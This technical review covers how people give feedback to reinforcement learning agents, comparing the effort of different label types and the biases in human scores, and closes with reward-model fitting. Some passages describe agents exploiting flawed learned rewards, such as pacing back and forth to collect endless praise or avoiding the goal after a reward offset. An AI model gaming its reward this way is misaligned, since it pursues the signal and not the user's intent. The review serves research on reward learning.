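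Few studies have used these measures to compare kinds of feedback. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Cui, Koppol and colleagues, 2021) noted that researchers had rarely discussed how the kinds compare. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from people. All 20 measured some effect on the people involved, but only five measured cognitive load.

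### Per label, per run and per improvement

Each label can be easy while the job as a whole is hard. Suppose a person watches $N$ runs, each of which takes $w$ seconds, and gives $m$ labels per run at $t$ seconds each. The total time is

$$T = N(w + mt)$$

Each label takes the person time $t$, and each run takes $w + mt$. Methods should be compared by the time they take per unit of improvement, which is $T$ divided by the gain in the agent's performance, because labels that are quicker to give can take more time overall if the learner needs ten times as many.

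In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) labelled single actions of a walking robot that had to find its way around obstacles. For each action, they said either that the direction was right or that the robot should turn clockwise or counterclockwise. They gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes, an average of less than 4.8 seconds each.

In simulations where a program supplied the labels, the learner needed five times as many good-or-bad labels as these directions in a billiards game, and almost ten times as many in the navigation task. The researchers consider the two kinds of label about equally hard to give. If a person also took 4.8 seconds to give each good-or-bad label, a 40-minute job would take between three and seven hours.

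The effort per label can also be misleading when people choose how often to respond. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort crates in a virtual workshop while a robot carried the crates around. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group received a prompt for every third crate and gave 9.2 labels per person on average. The other could open the form at any time and gave 5.2.

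Time per label did not differ clearly between the groups, but if each label takes the same time, 76% more labels take about 76% more time. NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ clearly either, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a real difference. These results therefore do not establish Coroiu and colleagues' conclusion that prompts produce more data without extra effort. The extra labels were also less useful, because 93% of the prompted labels were positive, compared with 78% of the voluntary ones, and they reflected how safe people had felt far less accurately.

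### Ratings and comparisons of short clips

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how rating clips differs from comparing them. Twenty people new to the tasks trained simulated robots. Seven trained a cheetah to run as fast as possible, seven trained a swimmer, and six trained a one-legged hopper to do a backflip.

Each person used both methods, in random order. In one half-hour session, they saw single clips of one to two seconds and labeled each one good or bad. In the other, they saw pairs of these clips and chose the better one. They filled in a questionnaire after each session and took a ten-minute break between the two sessions. The agent learned while they answered and kept training after they left.

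| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per minute | 14.03 | 8.7 |
| Seconds per label | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Labels in half an hour | about 420 | about 260 |
| Clips per minute | 14.03 | 17.4 |

A comparison took about 60% longer than a rating, but people got through more clips per minute when comparing. With the cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, which White and colleagues attribute mainly to pairs of clips that looked very similar.

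The questionnaire asked about mental demand, success, effort and frustration, in wording that matches NASA-TLX. People found comparisons more demanding and difficult than ratings, and felt more insecure and discouraged while making them. They thought they had done the task better with ratings. But they liked the two methods equally, and one participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. White and colleagues report medians and quartiles, but no statistical test.

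The agents that learned from ratings did at least as well on average as those that learned from comparisons. With the cheetah, the averages were similar, but one participant's ratings produced an agent that finished below −10, while most agents finished above 20. When White and colleagues compared only the three most successful users for each of the cheetah and the swimmer, the agents trained on ratings consistently did better, but this is weak evidence because the users were picked by their results. One author also trained both robots once with each method and did better with ratings. Both methods taught the hopper a backflip, and White and colleagues thought the backflip learned from ratings looked more like what they wanted.

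Both methods had the same half hour, so these results give some evidence of how much improvement each produced for the time spent, and ratings did at least as well. However, both kinds of label covered one or two seconds of behaviour and allowed only two answers. The study did not compare scores for whole runs with labels for single steps, and a scale with more classes might take longer to use.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, argue the opposite, that comparisons take little mental effort or training and vary less than scores because the person doesn't have to settle on an absolute scale. They rely on earlier work for this and did not test it. Christiano and colleagues observed that people compare clips more consistently than they score them, which supports the point about scales. A comparison could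 well take longer and feel harder than a score but still give a more consistent answer. White and colleagues measured the effort but left consistency and fatigue to future work.

The choice of pairs also affects how tiring comparisons are. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people compared robot trajectories that three methods had selected. The median NASA-TLX workload score was 1.83 for the best method and 2.33 and 2.67 for the other two.

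Comparisons take much more time and effort when the videos are longer. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) asked people to compare videos of an assistive robot. Covering every pair of 18 options would have taken 153 comparisons, but participants completed only about 41 in half an hour, or one every 44 seconds, and suffered severe fatigue. Even a sorting procedure that skips pairs whose order follows from earlier answers needs at least 53 comparisons in the worst case. Scoring each option once would take 18 judgements. Participants also tried describing what they wanted in their own words, using 73 words on average. On every part of the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, they rated this as less of a burden than making comparisons.

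### Judging a run and finding its best part

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, came closer to testing whether people find it harder to judge parts of a run than the whole. They recruited 72 online workers for a game in which a lunar lander has to touch down upright between two flags. Each person tried four ways of teaching it, with five questions for each:

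- They landed the craft themselves, using the keyboard.
- They watched one landing and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
- They watched two landings and chose the better one.
- They watched one landing and marked its best part with a double-ended slider.

Of the four kinds of label, people found marking the best part the hardest, most frustrating and most needlessly complex, and it took them the longest. Comparing two landings took more time and mental effort than giving one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people were less confident in their comparisons. White and colleagues found a similar difference with short clips, so it seems to hold for both clips and whole runs.

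But when Koppol and colleagues asked for an overall ranking, people put landing the craft first, comparisons second, thumbs third and marking last. The easiest method was not necessarily the favourite, as was also true for the participants who liked ratings and comparisons equally.

The participants also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and their reaction times did not match their own reports. With the lander, the only significant difference was that people reacted more slowly while flying it than while giving thumbs. Another 72 people did similar tasks with image captions. They rated marking the relevant part of the image as the hardest task, yet they reacted fastest to the circle while doing it. Koppol and colleagues suggest that the slow pace of marking gave people more chances to attend to the circle, in which case the fast reactions do not show that the task was easy.

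A person who marks the best part of a run does some of the credit assignment for the learner. They have to watch the run, remember it and search for where the good part starts and ends. Someone who reacts to each action as it happens doesn't have to search. These results are therefore a good reason not to make people explain every score afterwards, but weaker evidence that live feedback on each step is hard.

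### Judging every step

People can give live feedback without pressing a button for each action. In Zhang, Ji and colleagues' *GUIDE* (2024), 50 people with no training in the tasks moved a mouse up and down a window to show how well an agent was doing, and the learner read a value at every step. They did this for ten minutes in each of three games (bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek). The learner added their feedback to the game's reward. While they gave feedback, a second model learned to imitate each person, and it then provided the feedback for another ten minutes.

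In the two maze games, the agents' success rates were up to 30% higher than those of the same learning algorithm without human feedback. In Bowling, the advantage was slight. Untrained people can therefore give useful step-level feedback for ten minutes, at least when it supplements an existing reward.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues call human guidance "cognitively demanding", but they report no measure of workload. They found that people who scored higher on cognitive tests, especially tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes, trained better agents. Because people take time to react, the learner had to shift their feedback back by two seconds for bowling and one second for the maze games. In a task with ten steps per second, an uncorrected one-second delay would attach a person's approval to an action ten steps too late.

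Slower labelling removes the time pressure, but the right number still isn't obvious. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, asked 20 novices to reward a robot arm for moving towards a target. Each person saw eight separate pairs of a position and a movement, and used a slider to give each pair a reward. The learner had eight unknown weights, so it needed at least eight rewards, and there were no extra ones to average out an error.

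Half of the participants then practised with a second bar that showed the ideal reward, and the other half practised without it. Guidance reduced the total error in people's rewards by 83% on the skill they had practised and by 64% on a new one. The group without guidance did not improve significantly on either. The robot's path error also fell by 89% on the practised skill and by 70% on the new one, but the change on the new skill was not statistically significant.

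This supports the claim that step-level feedback is unintuitive, but part of the novices' error came from not knowing the reward formula. The ideal reward penalised large movements, so the move that reached the target in one leap earned the lowest reward, which a novice could hardly have guessed. Sun and colleagues did not measure workload or ask anyone to score complete movements, so it is unclear whether scores of complete movements would have been more accurate.

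People may also find it easier to say what the agent should do than to grade what it did. Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, compared spoken advice about actions with Policy Shaping, in which people approve or criticise actions. In their experiment with human trainers, advice could produce higher rewards with less frustration. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that people who suggested the next action were more accurate and helped for longer than people who judged the last one.

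The evidence that step labels are unintuitive is stronger than the evidence that they are more taxing than whole-run scores. To test the second claim, researchers would have to give the same people equal time with both kinds of label on the same task, then compare their workload and the resulting agents.

### What half an hour buys

Without such an experiment, a budget has to rely on assumed times. Suppose a run has 300 steps and takes 30 seconds to watch. A score takes 4 seconds, whether it covers the whole run or a segment, and a label for one step takes 2 seconds, including the time to look at it. To compare two runs, a person watches both and takes 4 seconds to choose.

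| What the person labels | Time | In half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A whole run | 34 seconds per run | 53 runs, 53 scores |
| Two whole runs, compared | 64 seconds per pair | 28 pairs, 28 choices |
| Six segments of 50 steps | 54 seconds per run | 33 runs, 200 scores |
| Thirty segments of 10 steps | 150 seconds per run | 12 runs, 360 scores |
| Every step | 600 seconds per run | 3 runs, 900 labels |

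At this rate, scoring 300 whole runs takes 2.8 hours. Palattuparambil and colleagues simulated 2,000 scores. For runs of this length, giving that many scores would take 19 hours and labelling every step would take 333 hours, although their own highway drives had at most 50 steps.

The row for ten-step segments, which last one second each, is close to what White and colleagues measured. Their participants gave about 420 ratings of one- to two-second clips in half an hour. The 2 seconds for a step label look optimistic, given that Schiavi and colleagues took up to 4.8 seconds. At that speed, a person could fully label barely more than one run in half an hour. The 4 seconds for a score matter much less, because the person spends most of the time watching. Doubling them to 8 seconds would reduce the number of runs scored in half an hour from 53 to 47. Keeping 4-second scores but playing the runs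 at double speed would raise it from 53 to about 95, provided that people still noticed what they needed to judge.

Labelling every step of a run takes a person about as long as scoring 18 runs, so it is worth the time only if it gives the learner at least 18 times as much information as a single score. It probably doesn't when the preference has only a few unknowns, such as one value per lane. In the hardest case from the theory, where every step has its own unknown value, the learner could need 300 times as many scored runs as labelled ones, and labelling steps would then take about one-seventeenth of the time that scoring would.

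A person could instead spend the same half hour labeling 900 single steps from hundreds of different runs, which would give the learner a wider range of situations than labeling every step of three runs. Whether this works depends on how much context the person needs to judge a step. A lane change, for example, may look pointless until the person knows that a truck was blocking the road ahead.

With live mouse feedback, a person could watch 60 runs in half an hour while the learner recorded 18,000 values, or ten per second. Nobody makes ten separate judgements per second, so most of these values would repeat the one before. The time per label would be close to zero, and the main burden on the person would be concentrating for half an hour without a break.

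### When runs get longer

A five-minute run at the same speed has 3,000 steps. Labelling every step would take 100 minutes, while scoring the whole run takes just over five. Scoring is still about 20 times faster, but a person can now give only about six scores in half an hour.

The person also has more to remember. A user who wants the car in the third lane can keep a rough count of its time there for 30 seconds, but after five minutes they are more likely to give a general impression. Coroiu and colleagues suspect that people answered their prompts based on the robot's most recent behaviour, even if an earlier close pass had made them feel less safe. The prompt also appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers. A score given at the end of a successful run could have the same bias.

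Attention is the other limit. White and colleagues' participants worked for half an hour at a time, people trained each agent in GUIDE for ten minutes, and Coroiu and colleagues capped their sessions at 15 minutes. Those results don't show how people would score after almost three hours, let alone 19. Split into half-hour sessions, scoring 300 30-second runs would take six sessions, and scoring 2,000 would take 38. The user's standards, or even their preferences, could change in that time.

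Scoring segments puts less load on the person's memory than scoring whole runs, and it takes little extra time. If the person pauses a five-minute run every 30 seconds to give a score, the run takes 340 seconds instead of 304. The learner gets ten scores instead of one for 12% more time. In half an hour, the person can give about 53 scores for segments, compared with six for whole runs. Palattuparambil and colleagues made the same compromise in the video game Pong. Its runs last up to 1,000 steps, so they trained their model on 50-step snippets, each with its own simulated score.

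In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated segments of simulated robot behaviour and generally did not find it difficult, according to their NASA-TLX answers. They did not try any other kind of label, so the study can't show whether whole runs would have been easier to rate.

Pauses interrupt the person's view of the run and can split a manoeuvre in two. Short segments also hide delayed effects, such as a lane change whose benefit appears a minute later. If the user's preference concerns how the whole run turns out, a final score is still necessary, and it takes only another 4 seconds. For a preference that builds up over time, such as staying in a lane, segments of about 30 seconds are a sensible starting point. They are long enough to show a complete manoeuvre and short enough to remember, and the person still spends almost 90% of the time watching.

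## What people's scores mean, and how to collect them

Most methods for learning from whole runs treat a score as the sum of the steps' values plus random error, which averages out as scores accumulate. But if people combine the steps in some other way, more scores make the learner more confident in the wrong step values.

### Worst moments and endings

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested a similar assumption about pain in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. In one trial, 32 students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which most still found unpleasant. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more.

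The choice depended on how the longer trial ended. Of the 21 students who reported a clear drop in discomfort during its last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief and split almost evenly. On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this hardly affected their choice.

According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. In a related pattern, called *duration neglect*, an episode's length has little or no independent effect on how people judge it afterwards (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993, *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*).

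Suppose a user watches a run whose three steps are worth −2, −2 and −8 to them, and then the same run with a fourth step worth −3:

| Run | Sum | Worst step | Last step | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −8 | −12 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| −2, −2, −8, −3 | −15 | −8 | −3 | −5.5 |

The shorter run has the higher sum, but a user who follows the peak-end rule gives the longer one the higher score. A learner that assumes scores are sums would attribute the difference in scores to the fourth step and value that step at +2.5, although the user dislikes it. An agent trained on that value would be rewarded for following every serious mistake with some milder ones.

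The students judged their own pain, whereas a person who scores an agent only watches it. Kahneman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman that is closer to scoring runs. Participants saw discomfort ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They rated the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The worst and last ratings together accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgements, and duration added only 3%. Doctors and nurses showed the same pattern when they judged how much patients had suffered during colonoscopies. The procedures took between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length was unrelated to the judgements.

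Fredrickson and Kahneman also found duration neglect for pleasant experiences. They showed 32 students film clips, each in either a short version or one about three times as long. On a scale from 0 to 100, the pleasant clips averaged 49.7 in the short version and 52.9 in the long one, a difference that was not statistically significant. One clip, of a puppy playing with a flower, scored slightly lower in the long version. Viewers had enjoyed the end of the short version, but by the end of the long one their moment-by-moment ratings had fallen to about neutral.

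None of these experiments involved scoring an agent. Kahneman and colleagues expect duration to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people anticipated. A user who counts steps in the third lane may also get close to the true sum on a short drive. The peak-end rule is more likely to affect general impressions, such as how safe or comfortable a drive was.

Ignoring duration does no harm if all runs are equally long, because the average value of a step is then the sum divided by a fixed number. Duration matters when a crash can end a run early. A car whose run ends after 20 steps in the third lane has the same average as one that stays there for all 50 steps, but a much smaller sum.

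### Judging decisions instead of results

People may also judge how well the agent chose its actions, regardless of how much reward those actions brought. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare clips by their *regret*. Here the word means the return that a single clip gives up compared with the best possible behaviour, and not the total loss over a learning process. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

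$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return the agent could still achieve from state $s$, and $\sum r$ is the sum of the rewards in the clip.

Their example has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car starts in a position where a crash is likely but escapes with a scrape. With a cost of 1 for a scrape and 50 for a crash, the values are:

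| Clip | Best return from the start | Reward in the clip | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The clip of the car heading for the wall has the higher sum of rewards, but most people would probably prefer the clip of the escape, as the regret model predicts.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game in which a van moves around a grid. They then collected 1,812 comparisons of short clips from 50 of them. The regret model predicted the answers better than sums did, but neither predicted them well. The typical probability that a model gave to the answer a person chose was 57% for regret and 54% for sums, where guessing would give 50%. (These are geometric means, calculated from the losses in the paper.)

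The difference mattered most when there was little data. With training sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, Knox and colleagues had chosen some of the pairs to help the model that uses sums. Without them, that model did worse than random driving.

Whole runs avoid much of this problem. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree if both runs start in the same state, continue until the task ends, and involve no chance. Drives that stop after a fixed 50 steps don't fully meet these conditions, because the car may be about to crash when the replay ends.

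Scores are also harder to learn from when drives start from different positions. Suppose one ten-step drive starts with the third lane clear, and another starts with a truck blocking it for four steps. A perfect driver would spend ten steps in the third lane in the first drive and six in the second. A user who judges decisions would give both drives full marks, but a learner that assumes each score is a sum of per-step rewards can't account for the equal scores. If several runs share each starting position, the learner can correct for the difference by fitting a separate constant for each position.

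The two models also differ when chance affects the outcome. If another car hits the agent and the agent is not at fault, the sum includes the damage but the regret does not. A designer therefore needs to decide whether users should count luck in their scores, and tell them.

Another danger is learning a reward that is off by a constant at every step. In a task where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, adding two points to every step turns the penalty into a bonus, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues point out that comparisons between equally long clips can't distinguish the two rewards, because the extra points cancel. Scores for runs of different lengths could distinguish them, but only if people take length into account. If speed matters, it is safer to set a penalty per step by hand than to infer it from the scores.

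*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies a learner that assumes people's preferences reflect sums of reward when they actually reflect regret. The learner ends up with the *optimal advantage*, which is how much each action loses compared with the best one. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so an agent that picks the highest value at each step still acts well. But the values are specific to the environment they were learned in and may be wrong in another.

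### Labels for single steps have their own distortion

Judging each step separately avoids having to combine steps, but people's standards still shift. In the virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, the judgements of people who had earlier seen a bad dog differed from those of people who had seen a passable one by the equivalent of almost three points on a scale from 0 to 10. Judgements also varied within each group, with standard deviations of more than two points.

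This *policy-dependent feedback* can be a sensible way to teach. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that it lets trainers give stronger feedback for larger changes and praise a good action less once the agent has adopted it. Their method, COACH, can use this feedback, unlike a learner that treats every label as a fixed reward.

An agent that treats praise as a reward to maximise can also get stuck in a loop. If a trainer praises every step towards a goal and ignores steps away from it, the agent can earn endless praise by walking back and forth.

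Whole-run scores probably shift in a similar way, since a mediocre drive looks better after ten crashes than after ten perfect drives. The experiment doesn't show how large this shift would be, because participants judged single steps and the researchers had told them beforehand whether their dog was bad, alright or good.

### A half-hour session

With 30-second runs and the times assumed earlier (4 seconds per score and 64 seconds per comparison), a session could look like this:

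| What the person does | Minutes | Distortion it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Writes down what matters in a drive, then watches a poor, a middling and a good example | 2.5 | Unclear or shifting standards |
| Scores 36 runs of equal length in shuffled order, with earlier scored runs on screen | 20.4 | Duration neglect, and judging each run against the last few |
| Scores six of the early runs again | 3.4 | Drift, which the repeats measure |
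| Compares three pairs on a slider, each with the same behaviour in a different order | 3.2 | Too much weight on endings, which the pairs reveal |

The reordered pairs test whether a user judges a drive by adding up the values of its steps. One drive might spend its first half in the second lane and its second half in the third, while the other does the reverse. The two sums are the same, whatever each step is worth. A user who keeps preferring the drive with the better ending isn't adding up steps, although they may also be thinking about where the car would go next. Telling them that the drive is over makes this less likely. Three pairs provide only weak evidence, but the answers accumulate over several sessions.

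If endings sway the user, the user can score each segment separately, and the learner can add up the scores. Each score may still depend too much on the segment's worst and last moments, but a mild ending can then distort only one segment's score. Endings may also sway users less if they know that the run will continue. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier study of conversations between strangers, in which the last part dominated people's overall judgement only if they believed that the conversation was over.

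Having people rate a run with a slider as it happens does not correct their final score. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the cold-water experiment without live ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, about the same share as with them. The live ratings are more useful than the final score because their sum takes duration into account.

### The question and the scale

The wording of the question can influence which rule people follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with the delivery game. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They asked three groups of nine people to compare clips, each with a different question:

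- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers towards sums by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to make people consider where the van ended up moved them towards regret instead, so a new wording is worth testing on a few people first.

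Training had a stronger effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught groups of ten people to calculate either the total reward or the regret of a clip, and each group's answers then more closely matched the rule it had learned. When people moved to a new game, only the training on total reward still worked. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out, and that group did report more trouble focusing.

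Better agreement with a rule did not always produce a better reward function. In the original game, the group trained on totals gave answers that fitted sums well, but the rewards learned from those answers were comparatively poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that sums cannot identify the reward, which is also why a constant added to the reward can go undetected.

These experiments used comparisons, but the same idea should apply to scores. When a preference builds up over time, the answer to "How much of the drive did the car spend where you wanted it?" is closer to a sum than the answer to "How good was this drive?"

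The number of classes on the scale matters too. White and colleagues tested scales with two to eight classes on the simulated cheetah. One author gave all the ratings, and each scale had three training runs. Scales with three to seven classes worked better than those with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that ratings become less consistent when there are too many classes, because it is hard to give each one a clear meaning.

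One expert and three runs per scale provide only weak evidence for any particular number of classes. Simulations in which a program gave the ratings also produced mixed results. A walking robot learned better with more classes, up to six, but a four-legged robot did better with two or three. The program divided the range of possible rewards into equal parts, which may have suited the four-legged robot badly.

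Five classes are a reasonable starting point, and White and colleagues give natural names for them: very bad, bad, ok, good and very good. Someone new to the task may need fewer.

*Anchors* are example runs that show what particular scores mean. White and colleagues showed novices videos of desired and undesired behaviour before the novices started rating. For a five-class scale, examples of "very bad", "ok" and "very good" runs would fix both ends and the middle. Showing the same anchors in every session gives the user a standard that doesn't depend on how well the agent has been doing lately.

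### Reference runs and repeats

Liu and colleagues built an interface that helps people keep their scores consistent. Next to each new run, it shows four earlier runs with their scores. Two are those with predicted returns closest to the new run's. The other two are those with the most similar movements, as measured by *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses time to line up two paths as well as possible. Users can revise those four scores and skip any run they find too hard to score.

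The references let people compare a new run with similar ones instead of with whatever they saw last. People can also revise scores they gave before they knew what the agent could do, and because the program stores every scored run, these corrections affect later training. They can skip a run instead of guessing, but a user who skips every ambiguous run leaves the learner with only the easy cases.

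The program chooses two of the references using its own predictions, which could bias the user's scores. If it wrongly predicts that a new run is about as good as one that scored 8, the user sees that 8 and may give a score closer to it. References chosen by movement don't depend on the predicted reward, so they offer some protection.

Liu and colleagues tested the interface on a task in which a robot arm presses a button, and about 300 human scores were enough to train a good policy. The test was very small (the paper gives the number of users as two in one place and four in another), and it did not compare the interface with one that had no references, so it can't show how much the references helped. The scale ran from 0 to 10, which is more classes than White and colleagues' expert could use well, but references may make a finer scale workable.

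Repeated runs show how much a user's standards have drifted. Suppose a user scores six runs early in the session and again at the end:

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early score | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Late score | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Change | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The average change is −1, with a standard error of about 0.26, so the user has almost certainly become stricter. The changes have a standard deviation of 0.63, and each contains the random error of two scores, so the error of a single score is about $0.63/\sqrt{2} = 0.45$ points. The learner can correct for the drift by fitting a separate constant shift to the scores in each part of the session.

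The repeats should appear without their old scores, and late enough that the user has forgotten those scores. If users see runs in the order the agent produced them, the agent improves while the users become stricter, and these effects partly cancel in the scores. Shuffling old and new runs together separates the two effects.

### Sliders that compare two runs

Another way to deal with drift is to have people compare two runs and indicate how much better one is. Both runs then face the same standard, even if that standard changes over the session. In Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, users do this with a slider between the two runs. They call the answers *scale feedback*. The slider runs from −1 (a strong preference for run Q) to 1 (a strong preference for run P), and they model its position as

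$$\psi = \frac{r(P) - r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

cut off at −1 and 1. Here $r$ is the user's value for a run, $\delta$ is the largest difference between any two available runs, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that difference at which the user pushes the slider all the way. If $\delta$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.7, a difference of 3.5 puts the slider halfway, and any difference of 7 or more puts it at the end.

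A plain choice shows only which run is better. A slider position short of either end gives the learner an equation for the difference between the runs, as two whole-run scores would. Both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are unknown, but they appear only as a product, so the learner has to estimate just one extra number.

In driving simulations with ten unknown weights, the learned weights matched the true ones better with slider answers than with a choice of three answers (one run, the other, or about equal). After 20 questions, with the best method for choosing questions, the match was 0.86 with sliders and 0.77 with the three choices, where 1 is a perfect match.

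Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot learned how to serve a drink. After ten questions, models trained on slider answers predicted people's further slider answers significantly better than models trained on choices did. But people rated the resulting robot movements about equally, found the three-way choice slightly easier, and did not consider the slider more expressive.

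The slider moved in steps of 0.1, but Wilde and colleagues assumed a random error with a standard deviation of 0.35, based on pilot trials. A typical error covered three or four positions, so much of the apparent precision was noise. Comparing two runs also takes almost twice as long as scoring one, so slider comparisons are probably most useful for linking scores from different sessions, where drift is likely to be greatest.

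### Which runs to score

As the agent improves, most of its new runs may fall into the same class. White and colleagues warn that this imbalance harms learning and gets worse with long training. Users may also respond by making finer distinctions among good runs, which changes what each class means. A pool that includes runs from early, middle and late in training helps with both problems.

Liu and colleagues use *clustering* to choose which new runs the user scores. The current reward model predicts the return of each run, and the k-means algorithm divides the runs into $k$ groups with similar predictions. The user then scores the run closest to the centre of each group. Suppose 40 of 50 new runs have predicted returns near 12, five are near 2 and five are near 30. With three groups, the user scores one run from each. If the program picked three runs at random, all three would come from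 the large group about half the time.

In their experiments, users or a simulated teacher scored runs more often at the beginning. The simulated teacher scored five of every ten runs, then ten of every hundred once the agent reached about a quarter of the maximum return. Early scores matter more because the reward model has learned little, although its predictions at that stage are also a poor guide to which runs differ.

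Two drives can have the same predicted return for different reasons, for instance one for its speed and the other for its lane. When the program clusters drives, it may put these two in the same group and show the user only one.

*Ensemble disagreement* addresses this by training several reward models on the same labels and picking the run on which their predictions differ most. White and colleagues used this method in their simulations, measuring disagreement by the standard deviation of the predictions. In the earlier example of an agent that drove fast only in the right lane, the three explanations predicted scores of 0, 20 and −30 for ten fast steps in the middle lane, a standard deviation of about 21. All three predicted −10 for ten slow steps in the left lane, so the user's score for that run would not have helped the program choose among them.

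Disagreement among the models helps only if the pool contains a revealing run and the models differ in the right way. If every model in the ensemble splits the credit evenly between lane and speed, they will all agree and may all be wrong.

When no revealing run exists, the program can create one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, train a model of how the environment works on random behaviour and use it to generate *synthesised runs*. They generate runs with four different aims:

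- The reward models disagree about the run, so a label is likely to change them.
- The predicted reward is very high, which exposes bad behaviour that the model mistakes for good.
- The predicted reward is very low, which adds examples of dangerous behaviour that a competent agent would rarely show.
- The run is unlike any that the user has labelled before.

For each aim, the program searches for the run $\tau$ that maximises

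$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how well the run serves the aim, $p$ is its probability under the model of the environment, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with a trap in one corner. During training, the agent started far from the trap and almost never reached it, but in the final test it started next to the trap. With synthesised runs, the reward model learned to recognise all the dangerous states, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from runs in the training environment failed in 75% of attempts. The reward model also learned about the trap without the agent having to enter it, which would matter even more for a real car.

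The right amount of realism depended on the task. Navigation required a low $\lambda$, because realistic runs from the training start would have missed the trap. In an image-based car-racing game, the most realistic runs worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that users can find unrealistic images hard to interpret, although in these experiments a program gave all the labels.

That program labelled every step as good, neutral or unsafe, so the experiments don't show how well people would score whole synthesised runs. One impossible moment might largely determine the score of an otherwise ordinary drive. In a simulator, a designer can often avoid this by scripting the missing behaviour instead, such as a slow drive in the right lane.

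## Fitting a reward function to scores

To train an agent, the learner has to turn scores for whole runs into a reward for every step. It usually does this with a *reward network*, a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a reward $\hat r(s,a)$. The sum of these rewards over a run $\tau$ is the run's predicted return, $\hat R(\tau)$. A *loss* measures how badly the predicted returns fit the scores, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on the network's rewards.

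When a predicted return is too low, training raises the reward of every step in that run equally, because the score covers only the run as a whole. The network can learn different rewards for different steps only because those steps also occur in other runs. Suppose a drive with five steps in the second lane and five in the third scores 5, and a drive with ten steps in the second lane scores 0. Training on the mixed drive raises the rewards for both lanes, and training on the other drive lowers the reward for the second lane again. Training settles when a step is worth 1 in the third lane and 0 in the second.

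### Matching the score itself

The simplest loss is the squared difference between the predicted return and the score $y_i$, added up over all runs:

$$L = \sum_i \left(\hat R(\tau_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

This is least squares again, with a network in place of a short list of unknown values. It assumes that a score is the sum of the steps' values plus an error that averages zero, and that the user's scale doesn't change. If both assumptions hold, the loss makes full use of the size of each score, since a drive that scores 8 has to be worth twice as much as one that scores 4.

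If the scale drifts, the network attributes the drift to whatever else changed at the same time. Suppose a user gives one point per step in the third lane and doesn't care about speed, but becomes one point stricter in the second session. By then, the agent has learned to drive fast:

| Session | Steps in third lane | Fast steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
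| 2 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

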